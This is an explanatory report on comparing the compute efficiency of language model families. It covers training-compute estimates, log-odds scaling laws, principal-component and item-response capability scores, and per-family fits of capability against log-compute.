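# Compute efficiency of model families: fitting capability to training compute across developers

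## Why is training compute alone not enough to compare models from different developers?

The compute efficiency of a language model is the capability its developer obtained per unit of training compute. Models trained with similar amounts of compute often score very differently on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. Anyone can run these benchmarks on the models released by developers such as Meta (Llama), Alibaba (Qwen) and Mistral AI, and outsiders can estimate the training compute of many of these models. To describe the differences in efficiency, researchers fit a capability score against the logarithm of training compute, with a separate efficiency term for each model family (models of several sizes that share a recipe). Most of the data for these fits come from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, released between 2022 and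 early 2025. Few of them reason at length before answering, so the fits describe an older generation of models than the leading developers now build.

### Parameters, tokens and training compute

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the function. Training means running the model on a large amount of text, comparing its predictions with the tokens that actually follow, and adjusting the parameters a little each time. Training compute, written C, is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in training.

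Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted those operations. When the model processes one token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again, or 4 more. With N parameters and D training tokens, the total is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

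*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens for its smallest model, so its training compute is C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² FLOPs.

The estimate C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, is rough. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the parameters that turn tokens into vectors, and they left out computation that grows with the length of text the model reads at once, which is small only when that length is modest relative to the model's width. The estimate also can't be calculated without a published token count. Nor does it show how compute was divided between model size and training data, so a large model trained on little text can have the same C as a small model trained on a lot of it.

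### The scaling law of a single family

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's performance to the resources used in training. The original laws concern loss, a measure of how little probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next; lower is better. In the common form that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out,

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−b)

where L∞ is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and A and b are positive constants. If one subtracts the floor and takes logarithms of both sides, the curve becomes a straight line with slope −b. Kaplan and colleagues, who fitted the law without a floor, found an exponent of about 0.05 for models of the best size for their budget. At that rate ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. The law is a local regularity, and different training regimes have different slopes.

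Benchmark accuracy behaves differently because it cannot go below 0 or above 100%. As compute grows, accuracy tends to stay low for a while, climb, and then flatten near the top; *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the relationship as roughly sigmoidal, that is, S-shaped. The usual way to straighten the S is to convert the score p into log-odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has log-odds of about 1, 88% about 2 and 95% about 3. Equal steps in log-odds thus correspond to smaller and smaller gains in percentage points near the ceiling, which is the flattening that the S-curve shows. For one family f the law then reads

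logit(score) = β_f × log C + α_f

The slope β_f is the gain in log-odds for each unit of log-compute, and the intercept α_f sets the height of the line. (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, write the same equation for the error rate, which reverses the signs.)

In the Llama 2 family, for example, Meta trained all four sizes on 2 trillion tokens, so training compute is proportional to model size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Touvron and colleagues report 45.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model, 54.8% for 13 billion, 62.6% for 34 billion and 68.9% for 70 billion. In log-odds, these scores are −0.19, 0.19, 0.52 and 0.80. A least-squares line through the four points rises by 0.95 for each tenfold increase in compute and is within two percentage points of every model's score.

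### What happens when families share one line

The values of α and β differ between families. If they were the same, more compute would always mean a higher expected score, whoever trained the model. The data that Ruan and colleagues collected on 77 base models (models before tuning to follow instructions) from 21 families contain counterexamples. BLOOM-176B used 3.9 × 10²³ FLOPs and scored 31% on MMLU, while Qwen1.5-7B used 1.7 × 10²³, less than half as much, and scored 62%. The difference is 1.3 in log-odds, more than Llama 2 gains from a tenfold increase in compute.

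| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOPs) | MMLU | Winogrande | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-176B | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10²³ | 30.9% | 72.1% | 12.2% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 7 billion | 4.0 trillion | 1.7 × 10²³ | 62.0% | 71.3% | 34.8% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 7 billion | 2.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10²³ | 31.1% | 64.0% | 33.5% |
| Llama-2 7B | 7 billion | 2.0 trillion | 8.4 × 10²² | 43.8% | 74.0% | 12.8% |

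These scores come from Ruan and colleagues, who relied mostly on public leaderboards. That is why Llama-2 7B's MMLU score is slightly lower here than in Meta's own evaluation.

Guessing makes the MMLU gap look smaller than it is. The questions have four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) accounts for this by adding a lower limit to the S-curve, so that only the part of the score above chance depends on compute. Measured that way, BLOOM-176B covered about 8% of the distance from guessing to a perfect score, and Qwen1.5-7B covered about 49%.

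Several differences that C does not measure could explain the gap between the two models. BLOOM was trained on about 2 tokens per parameter and Qwen1.5-7B on about 570. BLOOM's training text covered 46 natural languages and was about 30% English, according to *Investigating the Translation Performance of a Large Multilingual Language Model* (2023), while MMLU is in English. The gap also varies by benchmark. BLOOM is marginally ahead on Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning about what a pronoun refers to, but Qwen1.5-7B scores nearly three times as high on HumanEval, where the model writes short programs. The claim that one model is "twice as good for half the compute" therefore holds for MMLU but not for the two models in general.

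According to Ruan and colleagues, earlier work by Owen (2024) fitted compute scaling laws to public models from different families despite their possible differences in efficiency. Maia Polo and colleagues add that neither the slope nor the intercept depends on the family in Owen's best-performing versions. Pooling is useful because the law can then forecast the performance of a family that nobody has evaluated yet. Maia Polo and colleagues judge this approach more general but less accurate.

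Relying on training compute alone reduces prediction accuracy more on some tasks than on others. Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to weaker models and used them to predict how stronger models would perform on tasks such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Predictions from training compute were considerably worse than predictions from the models' results on other benchmarks. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, predictions from compute alone were reasonably accurate, possibly because averaging over many tasks removes noise. They were inaccurate, however, for Microsoft's Phi models, which were trained on synthetic text.

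Compute also helps predict the best scores that developers achieve with a given budget. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits an S-curve in log-compute to the upper boundary of scores rather than to the average. On four benchmarks, a boundary fitted to older open-weight models also held for the next generation, with a coverage error (the gap between the intended and actual share of models under the curve) of at most 2%. The boundary is useful for planning, but it does not explain why a particular family falls as far below it as it does.

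### Families and developers

The comparison depends on how models are grouped. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) defines a scaled model family as a set of models that share an architecture and a distribution of training text, and differ only in size and number of training tokens. Published families are usually a little looser, so a fair working definition is a set of models trained with largely the same recipe. A developer is the organisation that trains the models, and it need not be a company. For example, BigScience, which made BLOOM, was a collaboration of hundreds of researchers working on a French government-funded supercomputer (*BLOOM*, 2022).

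Model families from the same developer can score very differently at similar training compute. Meta's OPT-66B, with 66 billion parameters and only 0.18 trillion training tokens, used 7.1 × 10²² FLOPs, not much less than Llama-2 7B. In Ruan and colleagues' data, it scored 27% on MMLU, barely better than guessing, while Llama-2 7B scored 44%. Additional training can also raise one score while lowering another. Meta made CodeLlama-7B by training Llama 2 further on additional data, chiefly code, which raised total compute by about a quarter. The MMLU score fell by 13 percentage points, while the HumanEval score rose from 13% to 34%.

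A new model family does not necessarily perform much differently from its predecessor at equal compute, either. Llama 2 had cleaner data, a new mix of sources and some changes in architecture, yet lines fitted to the MMLU scores that Touvron and colleagues report for it and the first Llama are less than two percentage points apart at equal compute. Most of the improvement at a given model size, at least on this test, came with more training compute.

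*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyses 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and estimates one efficiency effect for each major developer. It also finds that two models from the same firm can differ in compute efficiency by a factor of more than 40. Because of this variation, a developer's average is a poor guide to the efficiency of any one of its training recipes.

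### Differences in efficiency or differences in kind

Ruan and colleagues propose one explanation for the scatter around a pooled line, which is that all families draw on the same few underlying capabilities, such as general knowledge, reasoning and programming, and differ only in how efficiently they convert compute into them. A family may be efficient at one capability and inefficient at another, so CodeLlama is consistent with this view. The view does rule out two models with the same capabilities performing differently on another task merely because they come from different families. Maia Polo and colleagues make the stricter assumption that, within each capability, extra parameters and tokens help every family at the same rate and only the starting level varies.

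Alternatively, model families may differ in kind, so that their scores don't reduce to a common set of capabilities. Forecasting performance on a new task would then still require knowing the model's family, and an efficiency figure estimated on one set of benchmarks would be of little use for predicting efficiency on another. *Predictable Scale* (2025) starts from a hypothesis closer to this view, that each family has its own scaling law once its architecture and data are fixed. Those laws concern loss, however, so the families could still share a common set of capabilities.

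The evidence on loss is mixed, and borrowing scaling-law constants from other model families seems useful but unreliable. Choshen and colleagues studied 485 pretrained models and found large differences between families in all five constants of the scaling law, including the rates at which adding parameters and data reduces loss. But when they borrowed the constants for model size from earlier work and estimated only the rest from the new family, they often predicted its loss well. For OLMo, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI, they predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 1% from a 1-billion-parameter training run. For OPT, the same approach gave errors of 15% to 37% when extrapolating to the largest model.

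Studying one family closely cannot settle how capability relates to training compute, partly because each family has few models. Ruan and colleagues put the usual count at three to five sizes per family, though their own table ranges from one (Mistral-7B) to eight (Pythia and OPT). Fitting a line takes two points, so a family with three sizes leaves only one to check the fit. A line through the two smallest Llama 2 models would predict an MMLU score of 77% for the 70-billion-parameter model, which actually scored 69%. Choshen and colleagues report that retraining a model from different random starting values can change the loss by up to 4%, and that one model with unusual results can spoil a fit to a small family. They call five models "a safe bet", but their fits also used many intermediate measurements from each training run, which benchmark tables rarely include.

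More model sizes would help with the noise but would not solve a second problem. The recipe is nearly constant within a family, so its effect is absorbed into α_f and β_f, with no other recipe to compare it with. Even a perfectly straight line for Llama 2 is equally compatible with both readings. The comparison therefore has to be made across families, but fitting a separate slope and intercept for every family and benchmark soon requires more data than is available. Maia Polo and colleagues call the estimation "hard (or impossible)" when a family has few models. They and Ruan and colleagues instead replace the separate benchmarks with a small number of capability scores measured on the same scale for every family.

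## What is a latent capability score, and what does it add to log-compute?

A latent capability score is a number, or a short list of numbers, that researchers infer from a model's results on many benchmarks. It is "latent" because nobody observes it directly. The idea comes from psychometrics, the study of mental tests. People who do well on one test tend to do well on others, which psychologists explain by a general ability. Language models show a similar pattern. Ruan and colleagues cite Ilić (2023), who found that a single factor explained 85% of performance on two public leaderboards.

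### Extracting the score

Ruan and colleagues start from a table with one row for each of their 77 base models and one column for each of eight benchmarks: MMLU, Winogrande, HumanEval, ARC-C (science questions), HellaSwag (choosing the right ending for a passage), GSM8K (school mathematics problems), TruthfulQA (truthfulness) and XWinograd (a multilingual relative of Winogrande). Where public leaderboards lacked a result, the researchers ran the evaluation themselves with standard software.

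Less than 1% of the cells stayed empty. The researchers filled each one with the benchmark's average as a first guess. They then extracted the main pattern in the table, replaced each guess with the value the pattern implied, and repeated these two steps until the guesses stopped changing.

The next step is principal component analysis. Once each benchmark's average is subtracted, every model is a point in eight-dimensional space. The first principal component, PC1, is the direction along which the points are most spread out. It consists of the eight weights w, whose squares sum to 1, that maximise the sum of (w · B_m)² over all models, where B_m is the list of model m's centred results. The second component is the direction at right angles to the first with the most remaining spread, and so on. A model's score on a component is its position along that direction, which is a weighted sum of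 its centred results.

If one keeps K components, the table is approximately

B ≈ γᵀS

Here B holds the benchmark results, S holds K capability scores for each model, and γ holds the weights that connect them. Each benchmark result is roughly a weighted sum of a few capability scores, with the same weights for every model, whoever trained it. Because the components are orthogonal, S = γB gives the scores directly from the results.

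PC1 accounts for nearly 80% of the variation in the table, and the first three components account for about 97%. Ruan and colleagues read PC1 as general capability, since it is a weighted average of all eight benchmarks. They read the second component as reasoning, with an emphasis on mathematics and code, and the third as programming. They chose these labels afterwards by interpreting the weights. When they broke down the table with a method that forbids negative weights, they got different components, two of which were correlated with each other.

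The last step connects the scores to a task outside the table:

logit(E) ≈ βᵀS + α

E is the model's error rate on the new task, β is a list of K weights and α is a constant. β and α are the same for every family, which reflects the hypothesis that all families share the same capabilities.

One of the fitted formulas shows how this works. To predict accuracy on GSM8K when the model writes out its reasoning (chain-of-thought prompting), the researchers removed GSM8K from the table, extracted three components from the rest and fitted the equation. Translated back into benchmark scores between 0 and 1, it reads

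logit(accuracy) = 5.03 MMLU + 2.04 ARC-C − 0.10 HellaSwag + 0.96 Winogrande + 1.75 TruthfulQA − 2.39 XWinograd + 2.58 HumanEval − 4.77

For Llama-2 7B, which scores 44% on MMLU, the right-hand side is −1.64, which corresponds to an accuracy of 16%. For Mistral 7B, which is almost the same size but scores 64% on MMLU, it is −0.07, an accuracy of 48%.

### Where compute is unknown or a benchmark runs out

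The capability score needs only benchmark results, so it can cover models whose training compute is unknown. The table that Ruan and colleagues compiled lists no training tokens or training compute for Mistral 7B, so a law in log-compute can't be applied to it. The score also covers proprietary models such as GPT-4, whose training compute OpenAI has not published. To include proprietary models, the researchers repeated the analysis on models tuned to follow instructions, and three components again captured almost all the variation, about 98.6%.

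They used those scores to predict performance on two collections of agent tasks, in which a model has to act over many steps. They held out the top 10% of models on each collection, which included GPT-4, and fitted the formula to weaker ones. The fitted formula gave HumanEval a large weight on both collections. Its predictions for the held-out models were accurate, but the test set was tiny. In a harder test that held out the top 20% of models on one collection, the formula somewhat underestimated performance.

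PC1 also works over a wider range of compute than a single benchmark, which measures well over only part of the scale. Across Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, compute increases 500-fold. HellaSwag rises from 31% to 76%, but MMLU only goes from 26% to 27%, which is close to random guessing. At the high end, Llama-3 70B used 7.5 times the compute of Llama-2 70B, but HellaSwag rose only from 87.3% to 88.0%, while MMLU rose from 70% to 79%. PC1 draws on both benchmarks, so it reflects both improvements. Ruan and colleagues say it can compare models across at least five orders of magnitude of compute. The base models in their table with known compute range from 1.3 × 10²⁰ to 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, a factor of about 48,000, or slightly less than five orders of magnitude.

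PC1 still has a ceiling. It is a weighted sum of eight benchmark scores, each capped at 100%, so it must flatten once models do well on all eight. Today's leading models would score close to 100% on most of these benchmarks, so PC1 would show little difference between them.

### Predicting tasks that the score has not seen

The claim that capability scores predict performance better than compute rests on a test of extrapolation. Ruan and colleagues fitted curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2 7B, then tested them on the 30 trained with more. They also used only the weaker models to extract the principal components and fill in missing values, so that no information about the stronger ones leaked into the fit. They fitted one curve using capability scores and another using log-compute, and compared the mean squared error (the average squared gap between predicted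 and actual accuracy) on the stronger models.

Log-compute also did worse on the word-unscrambling and Persian tasks and on GSM8K, with and without chain-of-thought prompting. For arithmetic tasks, the researchers lowered the cutoff to a quarter of its usual value because too many of the weaker models already answered almost perfectly. They also dropped GSM8K from the table for those tasks, since including a benchmark of math problems would have made the prediction trivial.

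Two further checks make it less likely that the result is an accident of the split. First, the researchers varied the share of models in the test set from 60% down to 5%. On tasks often described as "emergent" (those at which models seem to improve suddenly), forecasts from three-component capability scores had a much lower overall error than forecasts from compute in seven of eight set-ups. Second, the researchers published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama-3.1 405B. These forecasts were reasonable and again better than those from compute, but were somewhat off for GSM8K without chain-of-thought.

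PC1 alone may not keep this advantage over compute. Ruan and colleagues compared predictions using one to four components, and report that more than two gave better predictions than compute and that three gave the most robust ones. But fitting a family's efficiency usually requires one number per model. The second and third components account for only about 17% of the variation in the table, but performance on tasks that require programming may depend mostly on them.

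The log-compute baseline was also weak. It used the same curve for all families, so it could not capture the fact that Qwen gets more from its compute than BLOOM. A stronger baseline would fit each family separately. The researchers tried this for Qwen1.5 and OPT, which have unusually many sizes, and each fit extrapolated accurately on one task and badly on another. They conclude that such a fit typically needs at least five models. Capability scores therefore have a practical advantage over family-specific compute laws when families are small, but the comparison with a single pooled curve exaggerates how much information they add beyond compute and a family label together.

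### How circular is the prediction?

Predicting one benchmark from eight others shows that their scores are correlated, which may partly reflect ability and partly reflect format, prompting style or shared exposure to test material. A developer that trains on large amounts of exam-like text could raise its models' scores on both the eight benchmarks and the held-out one. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions leave out contamination, the leakage of benchmark data into training. Holding out strong models does not help, because the predictions for those models also use the contaminated scores.

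The objection is weaker for tasks unlike the eight benchmarks in the table. None of them involves unscrambling letters, so an accurate prediction on that task is evidence that the scores reflect something broader than test format. However, the extrapolated curve did not match the actual results on a task of converting words to and from phonetic notation, and the researchers suspect that their benchmarks don't cover that skill well.

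A developer knows a model's planned compute before training starts, but can calculate its capability score only after training and testing it. The formulas can therefore predict how a finished model will do on a new task, but not how good the next model will be. In July 2024 Ruan and colleagues revised their paper to stress that the predictions use benchmark results and not training FLOPs. To forecast an untrained model's performance, a developer would first have to estimate its score from its planned compute, which requires knowing the family's compute efficiency.

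PC1 also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Four of the eight (ARC-C, HellaSwag, Winogrande and XWinograd) test commonsense or simple reasoning, and Winogrande and XWinograd are versions of the same puzzle, so what the researchers call general capability is weighted toward those skills. A table with more programming tests would rank CodeLlama higher and Llama 2 lower. The researchers also left the scores in their original units, which gives more influence to benchmarks whose scores vary more. HellaSwag scores range from 27% to 89% in their table, while TruthfulQA scores range only from 32% to 60%. TruthfulQA scores don't rise reliably with scale, and in the Pythia family they fall from 48% for the smallest model to 33% for the largest.

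The choice of models matters in the same way. Four of the 21 families (CodeLlama, StarCoder, StarCoder2 and DeepSeek-Coder) specialise in code. They are probably a large part of why programming appears as a separate component, since models trained on ordinary web text tend to improve at programming and everything else together.

Some of the fitted weights suggest that a formula can predict well without describing any real dependence between skills. In the formula for three-digit subtraction, XWinograd has the largest weight, 34.3, while Winogrande has a weight of −8.0. Taken literally, the XWinograd weight means that a gain of ten percentage points on its multilingual pronoun puzzles would raise subtraction accuracy from 15% to about 84%. More likely, among the small models used for the fit, XWinograd scores happened to separate those that could subtract from those that couldn't. The weights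 are large because the formula relies heavily on the third component, along which the models differ little.

### What remains after compute is known

Within one family, a capability score adds little to compute. Ruan and colleagues find that PC1 rises almost linearly with log C in each family. If the relationship were exact, S = θ_f log C + ν_f, one could substitute it into the prediction formula and get

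logit(E) = (βᵀθ_f) log C + (βᵀν_f + α)

This is the ordinary compute law for that family, with a slope and an intercept. All the additional information in the score would then lie in differences between families. (In practice a model may also sit above or below its own family's line, and the score would pick that up.)

The five models below, from Ruan and colleagues' published table, show how a capability score differs from log-compute. They have nearly equal compute, so a law in log-compute would predict almost the same result for all of them. The third column is a plain average of MMLU, HellaSwag, Winogrande, TruthfulQA and XWinograd, a crude substitute for PC1.

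| Model | Training compute (10²² FLOPs) | Average of five benchmarks | ARC-C | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B | 7.8 | 63.5% | 56.1% | 15.9% |
| Llama-2 7B | 8.4 | 62.0% | 53.1% | 12.8% |
| Gemma 2B | 7.2 | 56.8% | 48.4% | 23.2% |
| OPT-66B | 7.1 | 54.6% | 46.3% | 1.2% |
| StarCoderBase | 9.3 | 46.9% | 30.3% | 34.1% |

The average ranks the models correctly on ARC-C, where compute could not have separated them. It doesn't help on HumanEval, because StarCoderBase has the lowest average but the best programming score. A single general score therefore adds a lot of information beyond compute for some tasks and none for others, which fits the finding that the predictions need more than one component.

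A proper version of this check would use all the models and three regressions for each held-out task:

1. logit(accuracy) = a + b log C
2. logit(accuracy) = a + d PC1
3. logit(accuracy) = a + b log C + d PC1

If the third regression's error on new models is well below the first's, PC1 contains information that compute lacks. If it is no lower than the second's, compute adds no information once PC1 is known, as the hypothesis of a shared capability space implies. Holding out whole families would be sensible, because otherwise most of a model's result can be predicted from others in its family. If replacing PC1 with a separate intercept for each family worked equally well, PC1 would be doing little more than identifying the family. Ruan and colleagues' paper compares the first kind of fit with the second but does not include the third.

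### Measurement error and model size

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, comes closest to such a check in a large sample. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. It requires that tests of the same ability agree with each other, and that they agree more closely than tests of different abilities do. If a mathematics test correlates as strongly with a history quiz as with another mathematics test, the results don't support treating mathematical ability as separate.

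Kearns used results for 4,395 models from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public site that evaluated open models under uniform conditions. He took each model's accuracy on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, such as parsing logical formulas or detecting sarcasm. He measured scale by number of parameters, not training compute.

The thesis finds fault with each of the usual approaches. Scale alone explains too little: an S-curve in log-parameters accounts for 52% of the variation between models on the subtask it fits best and 12% on the one it fits worst. The factor models that psychologists use have the opposite gap, because they contain no term for scale. Their equation is

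scores = loadings × factors + error

where the factors are the abilities and the loadings say how much each test depends on each ability. With no separate place for size, the largest factor tends to absorb it. Kearns points to Burnell and colleagues (2023), who found three factors in the results of 29 models. The most important one, which they called comprehension, had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count.

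Kearns describes principal component analysis as the factor model equation with the error term set to zero. Every benchmark has quirks, such as an odd answer format or confusing instructions, and a factor model can assign them to that benchmark's error term. Principal component analysis has to put all variation into the components, so the quirks end up in what the researcher calls capability. Kearns expects such scores to fit the benchmarks in the table too closely and to transfer less well to new ones.

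His alternative, the structured capabilities model, has both features. Each capability depends on the log of the model's parameter count plus a model-specific residual, and each subtask depends on the capabilities plus its own error term. He first corrected the scores for guessing and converted them to a log-odds scale, which made the relationship with size an S-curve.

The comparison with plain factor models gives the new model limited support. Adding size improved the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises complexity, from 222,038 to 218,743 (lower is better). Measures of absolute fit became slightly worse but stayed within the range that social scientists accept. Kearns also reports that a problematic dominant factor disappeared. One factor explained 72% of the shared variation in the ordinary factor model, while the two largest in his model explained 41% and 36%.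 His results suggest that the log-odds conversion was responsible, since a factor model with the conversion but no size term had shares of 41% and 37%. The three main factors in the combined model still follow parameter count closely, with R² values between 0.38 and 0.55.

To test prediction, Kearns left out one subtask at a time and estimated five capability scores from the other 18. Kearns then fitted a line to the 80% of models with the lowest results on the missing subtask and used it to predict the results of the top 20%. The errors below are mean squared errors on the converted scale, not percentage points. The last column excludes the Temporal sequences subtask, on which all three methods failed badly.

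| Predictor | Average error, 19 subtasks | Average error without Temporal sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 3.56 | 2.35 |
| Principal components | 1.47 | 0.99 |
| Structured capabilities | 1.16 | 0.89 |

Principal components beat parameter count on all 19 subtasks. The combined model beat principal components on 12 of them, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and most of that difference came from one subtask, Temporal sequences. The thesis therefore gives strong evidence that benchmark-based scores contain information that parameter count does not, but only weak evidence that accounting for measurement error improves those scores.

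These figures also resemble the results of the three-way regression. The combined model estimates capability from both the other subtasks and model size, whereas principal components use only the subtasks. Predicting from benchmark results instead of size reduced the error by more than half, and using both reduced it further by an amount that could be due to chance. The combined model and the principal-component model also treat error differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it suggests that scale adds little once other benchmark results are known.

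Correlations between the subtasks lead to a similar conclusion. The average correlation between pairs fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when Kearns removed the part of each score that log-parameters could explain, so most of the tendency for models to do well across subtasks remains when size is held constant.

However, parameter count is a poor stand-in for compute, so the score looks more useful than it would beside log C. Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B are nearly the same size, but Llama-3 8B used 8.6 times the compute because Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion. In the thesis, this difference counts as something size can't explain. Ruan and colleagues also found that model size gave much worse forecasts than FLOPs. Kearns's data split puts size at a further disadvantage, because the test set consists of the models with the best results on the subtask, and so by design includes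 models that did unexpectedly well for their size.

The combined model has a further drawback for measuring efficiency, which requires a capability score that was not itself calculated from scale. If a large model scores higher partly because the method took its size into account, a later regression of capability on compute will partly recover that assumption. PC1's correlation with scale is a problem for someone who wants to isolate mathematical reasoning, but not for an efficiency fit, which measures how capability rises with compute.

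### A single score from an incomplete table

Principal component analysis requires an almost complete table of scores, and few models have results on the same benchmarks. Old models have not been tested on new benchmarks, and developers rarely run old benchmarks on new models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, avoids this problem by estimating the difficulty of each benchmark together with the capability of each model. The data cover 179 models and 38 benchmarks but contain only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of a full table. The researchers dropped models with results on three or fewer benchmarks because they would have overlapped too little with the rest.

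The underlying equation is close to the item response theory that psychometricians use for exam questions:

score(m, b) = σ(a_b × (S_m − d_b))

S_m is the capability of model m, and d_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. The slope a_b is high if the benchmark's tasks are similarly difficult, so that models go from failing most of them to solving most of them over a narrow range of capability. σ is the S-shaped inverse of the logit. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The capability scores of two models that share no benchmark can still be compared if a chain of other models and benchmarks connects them.

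The researchers chose the values that minimise the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on large values. The data alone don't determine the scale, because adding the same number to all capabilities and difficulties, or doubling them all and halving the slopes, leaves every prediction unchanged. They therefore set Winogrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, the first version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, has 2.65. The formula gives GPT-4 a Winogrande score of σ(1.60), or 83%, a little below the 87.5% that Ruan and colleagues list.

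Because the model includes the S-curve, the scale doesn't have PC1's upper limit. When Winogrande stops distinguishing between strong models, harder benchmarks still can. The newest benchmarks are the least reliable part of the scale because few models have scored well on them yet. Most of their data therefore lie on the flat part of the curve, and the researchers think they probably overestimate these benchmarks' difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI keeps up to date, uses the same method with different units.

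The score fits the data reasonably well. It accounts for 71% of the variation in scores on average for benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% for those with more than 40. It also predicts a measure from outside the table, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. When a line was fitted to about 60% of the models with known values and tested on the others, capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data. This test guards against circularity better than another question-and-answer test would, although it still compares one set of tasks with another.

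A single capability score misses some differences between models on specific tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability implied and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test that involves images, Gemini models did better than expected and several Claude models did worse. Burnham (2025) ran a principal component analysis on essentially the same data and found a second component that combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, which he named "Claudiness". In the older open models that Ruan and colleagues studied, mathematics and coding went together in the second component. The secondary dimensions seem to depend on the period and the selection of models, but both analyses found a general first component.

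Epoch's score also depends on which benchmarks are included. Splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty and entering them separately would make it count twice, even though no model's answers had changed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges this and suggests working with individual questions where the data exist. The set of benchmarks also probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and some of the results come from outside sources that used different prompts and software for different models.

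Neither Epoch's estimation nor the extraction of PC1 uses training compute. A researcher can therefore plot either score against log C and treat any relationship as a finding. The distance between two families' lines can then be used to compare how efficiently they turned compute into capability.

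## How is a family's efficiency fitted and expressed as a multiple of compute?

The usual method draws one straight line for each family. In the notation of Ruan and colleagues, the capability S_m of a model m from family f is

S_m ≈ θ_f log C_m + ν_f

where C_m is the model's training compute. Logarithms of compute have base 10 from here on, so the slope θ_f is the capability that the family gains with each tenfold increase, and the intercept ν_f is the height of the line where log C is zero. If the capability score consists of three components, each family has three slopes and three intercepts. Nothing else in the model depends on the family, so these numbers have to carry all the differences in efficiency.

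Ruan and colleagues interpret the slope θ_f as the family's compute efficiency, but the slope is of little use without the intercept ν_f. They measure compute in units of 10²¹ FLOPs, so ν_f is the fitted score of a model trained with 10²¹ FLOPs. At 10²³ FLOPs, close to real models from both families, the fitted PC1 score is 0.12 for Llama 2 and −0.15 for OPT. The intercepts give the opposite ranking, with −0.92 for Llama 2 and −0.41 for OPT, but the Llama 2 intercept is an extrapolation because the family's smallest model used 84 times 10²¹ FLOPs.

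### How well do straight lines fit?

Ruan and colleagues plotted PC1 against log-compute for 12 of their 21 families. Seven of the other nine have only one or two models, too few to test a linear fit. The table shows their fits, with model counts and best MMLU scores from their data. R² is the share of the variation in PC1 that the line accounts for.

| Family | Models | Slope per tenfold compute | Intercept | R² | Best MMLU score |
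|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 4 | 0.58 | −1.29 | 0.96 | 60% |
| Llama 2 | 3 | 0.52 | −0.92 | 1.00 | 70% |
| Qwen1.5 | 7 | 0.43 | −0.52 | 0.97 | 77% |
| Llama | 4 | 0.38 | −0.64 | 0.98 | 64% |
| Qwen | 3 | 0.32 | −0.24 | 0.96 | 77% |
| Falcon | 4 | 0.29 | −0.44 | 0.94 | 70% |
| StarCoder | 4 | 0.19 | −0.60 | 0.97 | 32% |
| Pythia | 8 | 0.17 | −0.42 | 0.99 | 27% |
| BLOOM | 5 | 0.17 | −0.47 | 0.98 | 31% |
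| GPT-Neo/J | 5 | 0.17 | −0.43 | 0.95 | 27% |
| XGLM | 4 | 0.16 | −0.53 | 0.99 | 28% |
| OPT | 8 | 0.13 | −0.41 | 0.98 | 27% |

Every R² is above 0.9, but a high R² means little for a family with only three or four models. If compute had no effect and three scores scattered at random around an average, R² would still exceed 0.9 about one time in five. With four models, the chance is about one in twenty. An R² this high is much less likely to arise by chance for Pythia and OPT, which have eight models each.

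If the true relationship isn't linear, a smooth curve is a likelier explanation for a high R² than luck. Larger models in a family nearly always score higher, and any smoothly rising curve looks almost straight over a short range. The three Llama 2 models cover a tenfold range of compute. Their MMLU scores give an R² of 0.98 against log-compute in both log-odds and plain percentages, although the two can't both be exactly linear. The fit is therefore good evidence that a line summarises a family over the range its models cover, but weak evidence about what happens beyond that range.

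Some single benchmarks are nearly as linear as PC1. Averaged over families, R² is 0.97 for PC1, 0.96 for Winogrande and ARC-C, and 0.95 for HellaSwag. It drops to 0.71 for MMLU, where many of the smaller models score near chance, and 0.74 for TruthfulQA.

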